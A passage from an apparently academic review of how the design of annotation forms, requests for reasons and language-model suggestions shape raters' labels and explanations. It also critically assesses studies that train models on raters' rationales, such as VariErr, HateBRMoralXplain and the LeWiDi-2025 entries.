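The design of the form also affects which reasons raters give. Sullivan and colleagues first varied the instructions. They asked one group to mark the most important words and phrases in a review, asked another to mark all the relevant ones, and suggested that a third mark 10% to 20% of the review. The differences in wording hardly mattered. When the researchers counted how many of 18 people in each group had marked each word, the counts for any two groups correlated at 0.91 or higher.

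A small change to the software had a much larger effect. Most participants could drag the cursor across a phrase to mark it. When they had to click each word separately, the median share of words they marked fell from 14.2% to 5.7%, and it fell to 4.5% when the instructions also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases". In one review, half of the 18 people who could drag marked the whole phrase "worst movie I have seen". Three of 18 did so when they had to click, and one of 18 when the instructions also asked for "words" alone. Adjectives made up 17% of the marked words when people could drag, and 37% when they had to click and were asked for "words" alone.

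On the messages item, a rater who can drag might mark "secretly reads the messages", while one who has to click might mark only "secretly". A researcher comparing two datasets could mistake this for a difference in what the raters cared about. Agreement can mislead in the same way. Among participants who had to click, Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights was 0.29 when the form asked for words and phrases, and 0.38 when it asked for words, presumably because raters had fewer ways to mark their reasons and not because the reasons were more alike.

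Differences between people were larger than either effect. Participants agreed almost perfectly on whether a review was positive, but alpha for their highlights was only about 0.3, even when they used identical forms. When Sullivan and colleagues repeatedly drew three people at random from each group instead of using all 18, the correlations between groups with different instructions dropped to between 0.56 and 0.65. In a moral dataset with three raters per item, the highlights would probably depend heavily on who those raters were.

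One version of the form addresses a weakness in the study by Machidon and colleagues, where only raters who answered "wrong" chose principles for everyday actions. Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to highlight evidence for the label they had rejected as well as for their own. The median participant marked between 3.5% and 4.8% of the words as evidence for the rejected label. If Emil did this for the messages item, he could mark "secretly reads the messages" as evidence against his own verdict, which would show that he accepts Carmen's concern but gives it less weight. However, collecting both kinds of highlight took 3.8 times as long as collecting labels alone, and in two of the three groups that gave both, over 70% of participants marked at least one word for both sides. Such words are hard to interpret. Someone rating a moral item might mark "daughter" for both sides because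 a parent owes a child both privacy and protection.

Instructions may matter more for free text, because they can call for quite different things. Tan reproduces the instructions for a dataset of sentence pairs, in which workers had to highlight the essential words and then use them in their explanation. People in another project were told to write what they thought and not to be too formal. Anna would have little room to mention the girl's age under the first set of instructions.

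### Whether a request for reasons changes the label

In the relevance study, people who had to supply an excerpt also gave different labels. Individual workers' labels matched expert ratings 80% of the time when they had to supply an excerpt and 65% when they did not. Agreement between workers rose from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.79. Kutlu and colleagues ignored the content of the excerpts in this comparison, so the improvement came with simply asking for them.

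Workers may have been more accurate when asked for excerpts because having to justify an answer makes them think harder, and because inventing a plausible excerpt takes as much effort as doing the task honestly. Some careless workers may also have avoided the version that asked for excerpts. Experience doesn't explain the difference, since both frequent and occasional workers were more accurate in that version.

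The same request could affect moral labels in two ways. Raters might read more carefully and make fewer slips. Or they might choose the label that is easier to defend, much as some of Cushman and colleagues' participants rejected the distinction they had drawn based on physical contact. If Emil sides with the father out of sympathy but can't think of an argument, he may answer "wrong" because privacy is easy to write about. Either effect would make raters agree more, and without an expert answer to check against, researchers could not tell from higher agreement which had occurred.

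Kutlu and colleagues also used the excerpts to discard labels. Dropping workers whose excerpt had little in common with the others for the same page raised the majority's accuracy from 92% to 96%, although they report that another of their studies found the opposite. This would be a bad rule for moral data because it would remove Bilal, who agrees with Anna and Carmen that the father was wrong, but for a different reason.

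The evidence is clearer that what raters think about beforehand can change both their labels and their reasons. Munir and colleagues had 60 raters read a short story about a local dispute and then answer a chatbot's questions about their own experience. The software turned the answers into a first-person summary, which raters could consult while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling, and both groups wrote rationales.

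| | With the interview | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Agreement on harm (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |
| Rationales that draw on the rater's own experience, group or knowledge of similar rhetoric | 50.8% | 20.8% |
| Rationales that rely only on the literal wording | 12.5% | 40.8% |

The last two rows come from 240 rationales by 24 of the raters. Munir and colleagues conclude that the interview brings out relevant experience that raters would otherwise not use. They accept that some raters may instead have given answers they thought the researchers wanted. The summaries could also have suggested ideas to raters, since five of the 12 that the researchers checked contained something the rater had not said. Under any of these explanations, a rater's reason for an item can change with how it is collected. *Label from Somewhere* (2026)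 asks raters for similar reflection while they label, and describes it as demanding even for trained practitioners.

Averages can hide such effects. On the posts about gender, the average harm rating was nearly the same without the interview (2.94) as with it (2.88), but the interviewed group's ratings were more spread out. Some raters had apparently become stricter and others more lenient.

This study does not show how asking for explanations affected the ratings, because both groups had to explain theirs. Dataset makers could find out by asking a randomly chosen half of their raters for reasons and comparing the two halves' labels, including their spread. They would need nearly 400 raters in each half to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who answer "wrong" on a single item. Pooling many items would reduce the number of raters needed per item.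 Asking for the reason on a separate screen after the label would not replace this comparison, because raters know from the second item onwards that the question is coming.

### Suggestions and explanations from language models

Raters can be influenced by other people's reasons as well as by being asked for their own. In a two-stage version of the relevance task, a second worker saw the first worker's label and excerpt before answering. The second workers corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. This procedure is useful when a question has a right answer, but on a moral item it could spread one rater's opinion to the next.

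Language models make this problem worse because a model can give every rater the same opinion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 410 raters and over 7,000 judgements. In the main experiment, five people assigned themes to each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Some saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text labelled as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the form.

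Without suggestions, a majority of raters chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Unaided raters applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while raters who saw the suggestions as plain text applied it to 19. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against the raters' labels, its F1 score was 0.47 with the unaided labels and 0.79 with the labels made after seeing suggestions, although the model's answers were the same.

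Raters took between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt with the suggestions and 54 seconds without them, though some of the increase may come from an extra question about whether the suggestions had helped. Raters who saw suggestions also felt more confident. Anyone who judged the labels only by confidence and agreement would conclude that they had improved.

These raters saw suggested labels without explanations, and the themes were not moral verdicts. But explanations can have a similar effect. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), raters decided whether social media posts were advertisements. Every group that saw explanations from ChatGPT agreed more with the model's predictions than the corresponding group without explanations. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written rationales sway how plausible people rate an answer.

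The order of events may matter. In MM-SCALE, the software questioned raters only after they had entered their own ratings, and the raters changed just 7% of the ratings it questioned. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but recording a rater's own answer first at least preserves it.

Raters can also secretly give a chatbot the item and their chosen label and ask it for an explanation. That explanation would be useless as evidence of the rater's reasons, because a chatbot can defend either label. Machidon and colleagues found that commercial models choose more similar principles than people do, so chatbot explanations would also make raters look more alike than they are. Munir and colleagues tried to prevent chatbot use by asking raters to use their own words, blocking pasted text and relying on the recruitment platform to screen out suspiciously fast submissions. A rater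 could still retype an answer from another window.

### Missing answers and the work of coding

Making reasons optional reduces the cost, but comparing two raters requires a reason from both. If 64% of judgements come with an explanation, as in the MoralMoments experiment, and raters skip the question independently, both raters in a pair will give one only 41% of the time. The missing explanations are also unlikely to be a random sample, because raters who feel sure of a verdict but can't say why have the strongest incentive to leave the box empty.

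Raters who are required to give reasons sometimes write filler. Munir and colleagues analysed rationales from 12 interviewed raters, two of whom ended all ten of their rationales with the same sentence, whatever the post was about. Kutlu and colleagues let workers type a set phrase when they found no text on the page to support their judgement, and workers did so about 10% of the time. A moral dataset could include a similar option for raters who cannot explain their label, so that researchers could tell them apart from raters who skipped the question.

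Somebody then has to sort the explanations. A dataset with 10,000 items and five raters per item would contain 50,000 explanations. If a coder needed half a minute for each, sorting them once would take about 417 hours, and a second coder would have to repeat at least part of the work to check it.

Careful coders agree fairly well. In the study by Munir and colleagues, two coders reached a kappa of 0.84 on whether a rationale drew on the rater's own position. In the study by Riedler and colleagues, one person classified all 850 pairs of explanations, and a second person coded 101 of them and agreed on 89.1% (kappa 0.74). At that rate, the second coder would have classified about 93 of the 850 pairs differently. Those differences would hardly affect the large categories, but only 14 pairs combined a changed label with an unchanged reason, and a different coder could easily have found half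 or twice as many.

Sorting moral explanations is harder because coders have moral views too. A coder who regards any breach of privacy as a form of harm might put Carmen's reason in the same category as Bilal's, while another coder would separate them. Language models can do the sorting cheaply, and the one Chen and colleagues used was fairly accurate at finding mentions of the vote. But finding mentions is much easier than deciding whether two people object to the same thing.

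## Training models on raters' reasons

Researchers can also train a language model on raters' reasons without sorting them first. If the reasons contain information about how raters judge, a model trained on labels and reasons should predict labels on new items better than a model trained on labels alone. But the model could also do better because a reason adds text about the item, which might help no matter who wrote it, or because some reasons reveal the label.

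### Three ways to train on a reason

The oldest method steers the model towards highlighted words. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko used highlights to improve text classifiers in 2007. Researchers later applied the idea to *attention*, the weights that set how much each word contributes to a language model's representation of a text, and HateXplain brought it to hate speech in 2021. The model learns by minimising a loss with two parts:

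$$\ell = \ell_{\text{label}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(a_i - r_i)^2$$

The label part shrinks as the model gives the correct label a higher probability. In the attention part, *a* is the share of attention on each word, *r* is 1 if the rater highlighted the word and 0 if not, *L* is the number of words, and α sets how much the highlights count. Because the shares add up to 1, this part is smallest when the model spreads its attention evenly over the highlighted words and gives none to the rest. If Anna highlights "secretly reads the messages" in the messages item, each of those four words should get a quarter of the attention.

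Another method trains the model to write the explanation along with the label. e-SNLI made this possible for a large set of sentence pairs, although with explanations collected afterwards. For an item *x*, a label *y* and an explanation *e*, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(e \mid x, y)$$

This version writes the label before the explanation. The explanation can't change a label the model has already written, so it can help only by changing the model's parameters during training. A model that writes the explanation first can base the label on it, but a bad explanation may lead to a bad label.

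Reasons can also help a model predict a particular rater's answers. The model receives some of the rater's earlier items, labels and explanations, and predicts that rater's label for a new item. If Emil has defended several verdicts by putting a child's safety above other concerns, the model might predict that he will side with the father. The model should not receive Emil's explanation for the new item, because it would nearly reveal the label, and anyone who can ask him for the explanation can also ask him for the label.

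### Steering attention with moral highlights

Vargas and colleagues trained two existing language models on the moral highlights in HateBRMoralXplain, BERTimbau, which is specialised in Brazilian Portuguese, and mBERT, which covers many languages. One task was to detect hate speech, and the other was to identify which of the five moral foundations, if any, a comment expressed. The researchers trained each model with and without the attention part of the loss and tested it on a tenth of the 7,000 comments. Because all the highlights came from the first rater, the models could not learn how the two raters differed.

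The table shows the models' accuracy and how well the words they relied on matched the words humans highlighted. The match is an F1 score computed for each comment and then averaged, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Accuracy, hate speech | Match, hate speech | Accuracy, moral categories | Match, moral categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, labels only | 53.4% | 0.883 | 27.0% | 0.966 |
| mBERT, with highlights | 54.1% | 0.895 | 21.1% | 0.966 |
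| BERTimbau, labels only | 90.3% | 0.846 | 72.0% | 0.725 |
| BERTimbau, with highlights | 91.1% | 0.896 | 72.3% | 0.966 |

Highlights barely changed the accuracy of the better model's labels. With highlights, BERTimbau correctly classified 638 of the 700 test comments as hateful or not, up from 632 without them, and got the moral categories right on two more comments. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. (Vargas and colleagues put the accuracy gain on hate speech at 0.04 percentage points in their text, but their results table shows 0.85.) mBERT got the moral categories right on 41 fewer comments with highlights. Of the four older, simpler designs the researchers also tried, the one with highlight-guided attention was the least accurate on hate speech, at 80.1%.

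Highlights may have had little influence on training. Vargas and colleagues report an attention weight of 0.001. If this is α, then on the messages item, moving the model's attention from an even spread to Anna's four words would reduce the loss by less than 0.0001, while raising the probability it gives the right label from 90% to 91% would reduce the loss by about 0.011. Eilertsen and colleagues set the weight at 10 in a similar method, published in 2025, that uses ordinary hate-speech highlights.

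Vargas and colleagues put more emphasis on the explanations, which match the human highlights better after training. But a close match is a poor sign that a model has learned the raters' reasons. Half of the comments are hateful, so mBERT's 53.4% is little better than guessing. Yet without training on the highlights, it matched them more closely than BERTimbau did. On moral categories, BERTimbau needed training on the highlights to reach a match score of 0.966. mBERT reached the same score without it, even though nearly three quarters of its answers were wrong. The length of the highlights may be one reason. Those for harm average nine words, so a model that relies on nearly every word of a short comment will match them well.

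The figures for moral categories are also inconsistent. Vargas and colleagues report a second measure of the match, the share of comments with a Jaccard index above 0.5. By their formulas, any comment with an F1 score above two thirds meets that threshold. An average F1 score of 0.966 therefore requires at least about 90% of comments to meet it, but the paper reports 24%.

Two further tests measured how much BERTimbau's predictions depended on the selected words. Deleting those words from the comments lowered the model's confidence in its hate-speech label by 0.153 if it had trained on highlights and by 0.173 if it had not. Keeping only those words lowered its confidence by 0.043 with highlight training and by 0.066 without. The model trained on highlights therefore relied less on the remaining text, but also slightly less on the words it had selected.

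Explanations from Eilertsen and colleagues' method, which uses ordinary highlights, matched human highlights less well than those from the method using moral highlights (0.745 against 0.896). Vargas and colleagues take this as an advantage of moral highlights. However, each method was scored against its own kind of highlight, so the gap may only mean that moral highlights are easier to match.

### Predicting each rater's label

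VariErr was one of four datasets in a 2025 competition for models that learn from disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of 15 teams. In one task, teams predicted how each rater had labelled each item. VariErr's raters could choose more than one label, so each rater's answer counts as three yes-or-no decisions, one for each possible label. The error rate is the share of these decisions that a system got wrong. VariErr's test set has only 50 items, or about 600 decisions.

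The three best systems on VariErr all used the raters' explanations. Leonardelli and colleagues conclude that explanations consistently improved performance, and the results of the winning team, twinhter, appear to support this. The table compares twinhter's errors with those of a program that always gives the most common answer.

| Dataset | Raters | Explanations in the data? | Most common answer | twinhter |
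|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | No | 0.239 | 0.228 |
| Irony | 506 | No | 0.316 | 0.319 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | Yes | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| VariErr | 4 | Yes | 0.345 | 0.124 |

The system was hardly better than the simple program on the datasets without explanations and far better on the two with them. But those two also have just four raters each, so the system had hundreds of labels from which to learn each rater's habits. The organisers withheld the labels of the test items, but if they left the explanations for those items in the files, a system could have worked out many of the labels from them. The low error would then be weak evidence of what the system had learned from the training data.

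*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), by the team that came second overall, reports a cleaner comparison. Without training a model for this task, the team gave three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B) ten of a rater's earlier items with that rater's labels, and asked them to predict the rater's label on a new item. They ran the same test with the rater's explanations added to the ten examples. They chose the examples in two ways, by similarity to the new item or by how often the rater used each label, which gives six comparisons across the three models.

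Explanations lowered the error on VariErr by 0.02 in all four comparisons with GPT-4o and Haiku, and raised it by 0.01 and 0.03 in the two with Llama. A change of 0.02 is about 12 of the 600 decisions. The lowest error, 0.22, came from Llama without explanations. Ignatev and colleagues write that explanations help more when the goal is to predict the spread of labels on an item. On VariErr this is true only of GPT-4o, and explanations made the predicted spread worse in the other four comparisons. On the paraphrase data, they improved it in four of six comparisons.

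Neither result shows whether explanations help with new raters, because every rater in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data. Explanations might be most useful for new raters, because an identifier doesn't help with them, while five labels with explanations might reveal more about a person than five labels alone.

### A jump of more than 20 points

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* reports a much larger gain on the same VariErr test items. Sarumi and colleagues measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels. They report 70.5 out of 100 for a classifier given the rater's identity, and up to 93.9 when they add a model that generates the rater's explanation. They conclude that modelling explanations substantially improves label prediction.

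Their system has two parts. A classifier combines the text with the rater's identity, age, gender, nationality and education, and predicts that rater's labels. A second language model, the explainer, then learns to write what the rater wrote. Sarumi and colleagues built two versions of the explainer:

- The *unconnected* explainer receives only text. During training, its prompt contains the sentence pair, a description of the rater and the rater's correct labels. At test time, the classifier's predicted probabilities are inserted into the prompt. This version scored 92.3.
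- The *bridge* explainer also receives the classifier's internal representation of the item and the rater. At test time it gets this representation and a prompt, but Sarumi and colleagues do not specify whether the prompt contains labels. This version scored 93.9.

The explanations cannot improve the classifier in either version, so the gain must come from something else. The unconnected explainer passes nothing back to the classifier, and the researchers froze the classifier's parameters while they trained the bridge.

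The new classifier may be better than the earlier one. The 70.5 comes from a previous paper, and Sarumi and colleagues do not report how the new classifier performs without an explainer. But if both versions took their labels from the same classifier, they should score the same for each rater, and for one rater macro-F1 is 87.9 with the unconnected explainer and 94.3 with the bridge. The classifier may have been trained separately for each version, or the labels may come from the explainer's output. If they come from the explainer, correct labels in the bridge's test prompt would explain its score, since the explainer could copy them. Such a leak would not explain the unconnected explainer's 92.3, because that explainer has only the classifier's probabilities to copy.

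One published output from the unconnected explainer adds to the doubt. Its sentence pair concerns whether investment in the financial sector explains a rise in productivity. The rater argued that information technology, not finance, was the cause, which supports "contradicts". The explainer generated the same argument and then copied the probabilities from its prompt. In the order that Sarumi and colleagues give, these are 0.25 for "contradicts", 0.22 for "follows" and 0.55 for "neither". The classifier apparently gave the highest probability to a label that the rater had not defended. This is only one case, but it would be unexpected from a classifier that is nearly always right.

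The scores are also far better than other results on these data. The bridge version reproduced a rater's exact set of labels 92.4% of the time. When a rater chooses one label and the system another, two of the three yes-or-no decisions are wrong, so 92.4% corresponds to an error rate of about 0.05, less than half the competition winner's. The same three researchers had entered the competition, in the paper that supplied the 70.5 baseline, and their entry's error rate of 0.345 was no better than that of always giving the most common answer.

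The jump from 70 to 94 is too large to be due to the small test set. With 50 items and four raters, a score could be off by several points, which makes the difference between 92.3 and 93.9 meaningless.

With the bridge, the system was best at predicting the labels of the rater whose explanations it imitated worst. Macro-F1 for that rater was 95.5, although the generated explanations had a word overlap of only 17.9 out of 100 with the real ones. For the rater whose explanations it imitated best (an overlap of 34.1), macro-F1 was 92.5. If learning to explain helped the system predict labels, it should do best on the raters whose explanations it imitates best. Four raters are too few to establish a pattern, but these results do not support the claim. A simple test, still missing, would be to run the new classifier on the same 50 items without an explainer.

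### Training on the contrast between two raters

Anna and Carmen both answered "wrong", but for different reasons. A model could learn from this contrast what is distinctive about each of them. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) call their version of this idea *cross-annotator preference optimisation* in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*.

They first trained a separate copy of a small language model for each rater, to write that rater's labels and explanations. They then continued training on pairs of responses to the same item. To build Anna's model, for example, they would treat Anna's response as preferred and Carmen's as rejected. Carmen's response is not wrong, just less typical of Anna. The loss for each pair is

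$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(\text{Anna}) - r(\text{Carmen})\,]\big), \qquad r(z) = \log \frac{P_{\text{now}}(z)}{P_{\text{start}}(z)}$$

Here *r* measures how much more likely the model has become to write a response *z* since this stage began, σ turns the difference between the two values of *r* into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the model responds. Both values start at zero. The loss falls as Anna's response becomes more likely relative to Carmen's. On VariErr, Chen and colleagues used only pairs of responses with the same label, so that the model had to learn from the explanations.

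The table compares the models before and after this stage. The judge, another language model, compared a generated response with the four raters' real responses to the same item and picked the most similar one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| VariErr | Qwen3 4B, before | After | Llama 3.2 3B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label for the rater | 63.8% | 62.7% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
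| Judge picks the right rater | 30.0% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 29.7% |

The contrasts made the responses slightly more recognisable but did not improve the labels. On the paraphrase data, the judge's accuracy rose from 51.2% to 56.0% for Qwen3 and to 53.0% for Llama, and exact scores improved by a point or less. Training on a rater's whole record still worked better than showing the model examples. With 50 of the rater's labels and explanations plus a written profile in the prompt, Qwen3 correctly predicted 54.5% of the labels in VariErr. The main comparison does not include a model trained on the same labels without explanations, so it does not show whether the explanations contributed to the trained model's 63.8%.

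Chen and colleagues also tested how well programs could identify the human raters from their responses. One program, which used features such as length and words like "might", identified the author of a single VariErr response 50.2% of the time. Another, which analysed the meaning of responses after the researchers had removed much of what came from the item, was right 56.5% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 responses by the same person. The researchers conclude that raters have stable ways of labelling and explaining that are hard to see in one response.

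This helps a model imitate a rater but is less useful for explaining a disagreement. A rater's recognisable habits include writing style as well as what the rater considers important. If Anna writes long sentences and Carmen short ones, a program can tell them apart without knowing that Anna cares about the girl's age. Chen and colleagues removed the features of style they had measured and found that raters were still recognisable, so habits of thought probably matter too. But to learn why Anna and Dina disagreed about one father, a researcher needs their explanations for that item, not a summary of 50 others.

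### Explanations that no rater wrote

Some researchers avoid the cost of human explanations by having a language model write them. In the competition, Staliūnaitė and Vlachos used this method to predict the spread of labels on each VariErr item. As Leonardelli and colleagues describe it, the system generated 128 explanations per item and used another model to group those that implied one another. It then measured how varied the groups were with *semantic entropy*:

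$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where *p* is the share of explanations in group *c*. If all 128 explanations made the same point, *H* would be zero. If half condemned the father because of the girl's privacy and the other half defended him because of her safety, it would be about 0.69. The idea is that explanations for different labels will not imply one another if an item is ambiguous. The system combined this measure with a numerical representation of the text to predict how the raters would divide.

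It tied for first place on this task, with an average distance of 0.308 from the real spread. A perfect score is 0, and always predicting the most common spread gives 0.595. The other winner, twinhter, scored 0.233, but the difference was not significant with so few items. The ranking compares whole systems, so it does not show how much the generated explanations helped beyond the text alone.

Researchers have also used generated explanations as extra input for detecting hate speech. Vargas and colleagues describe SHIELD, a 2024 system by Nirmal and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 writes a rationale for each post and a classifier labels the post using both its text and the rationale.

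These explanations are evidence of which arguments an item allows, but not of which ones raters had in mind. For the messages item, a model might well produce arguments about both a nine-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, which would alert a researcher that the item leaves out the age. But the researcher would not learn from them that Anna had pictured one and Dina the other. The model might also miss unusual views, since models' reasons tend to vary less than people's.

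### Three controls

To show that raters' reasons improve a model, researchers need to rule out three other possibilities. One is that spending the same money on more labels would have helped more. VariErr's training set in the competition has 388 items. If giving reasons makes labeling take 2.5 times as long, as in the film-review study, the same budget would pay for labels on 970 items. Researchers should therefore compare a model trained on the 388 explained items with one trained on 970 items without explanations. The usual comparison is with a model trained on the same 388 items without explanations, which ignores the cost of collecting the reasons.

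Another possibility is that any sensible text about the item would help as much as the rater's own reason. Researchers can test this by swapping reasons between raters who chose the same label. If a model predicts Anna's labels equally well after training on Carmen's explanations, it has learned something about the items but nothing about Anna's reasons. The raters must have chosen the same label because otherwise the explanations would contradict the labels, which would itself harm the model. When raters give their reasons by highlighting words, researchers can also highlight the same number of random words to check whether it matters which words the model attends to.

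The last is that the explanation gives away the label. Explanations that point out missing information mostly accompany the label "neither", and Hong and colleagues found that those based on wording or sentence structure tend to accompany "follows". A phrase such as "the text doesn't say" can therefore reveal a label without naming it. Researchers could remove such phrases, then train a program to guess the label from the remaining text without seeing the item. If it succeeds, the text still reveals the label. Moral explanations would be especially hard to clean. "Her messages are her own business" has no telltale phrase to remove, but it clearly condemns the father. It is safer not to give the model explanations for test items at all.

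The table shows which controls each study's main experiments included, along with the basic comparison of the same data with and without reasons.

| Study | Same data without reasons | Equal budget | Reasons exchanged | Label clues controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Not needed, since highlighted words are part of the item |
| Ignatev and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, explanations come from other items |
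| Sarumi and colleagues | No, the baseline is from an earlier paper | No | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Only to analyse the data | Partly, contrasting responses share a label |

Chen and colleagues came closest to swapping reasons between raters. They randomly reassigned each item's explanations among the four raters 5,000 times, and found that writing habits differed much more between raters in the real data than in the shuffled data. This shows that the raters have distinct habits, but they did not train a model on the shuffled explanations to see whether it would do worse. The best-controlled comparisons show the smallest gains. Reasons added six correct labels out of 700 in one study, raised or lowered the error by 0.01 to 0.03 in another, and left label accuracy the same or slightly lower when the model could learn only from explanations.

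### How little of this concerns moral judgement

Only the study by Vargas and colleagues used moral categories, and its raters classified the moral concerns in other people's comments. None of these studies trained a model on people's explanations of their own moral verdicts.

Some evidence from related material suggests that models trained on labels alone could be improved. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) studied arguments in which four raters had identified the underlying values. One argument was that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas into politics. One rater might connect this with equal opportunities for everyone, and another with achievement and personal security. The researchers trained models to predict each rater's choices and inferred a disagreement wherever the predictions differed. The models' F1 scores for detecting disagreements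 were between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than the 0.51 for random guessing. The best of these models found only 40% of the disagreements.

Models trained directly to predict whether raters would disagree scored between 0.65 and 0.80, but they had the advantage of extra paraphrased examples that Homayounirad and colleagues gave them. These models can flag a contested argument but can't show who will disagree or why. The study used no reasons from raters, so adding them would be an obvious way to test whether reasons make predictions for individual raters more accurate.

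A test with moral highlights would not require new data, because HateBRMoralXplain has two raters' highlights on about 18 times as many items as the VariErr training set. Researchers could train a model to predict each rater's moral categories from her own highlights, then retrain it with the other rater's highlights on comments where both chose the same category. If the swap made no difference, the highlights would contain nothing specific to the rater that the model could use. Free-text explanations of moral verdicts are much scarcer. Machidon and colleagues collected them for 200 items, with three raters each, which is enough for examples in a prompt but probably too few to train a model.
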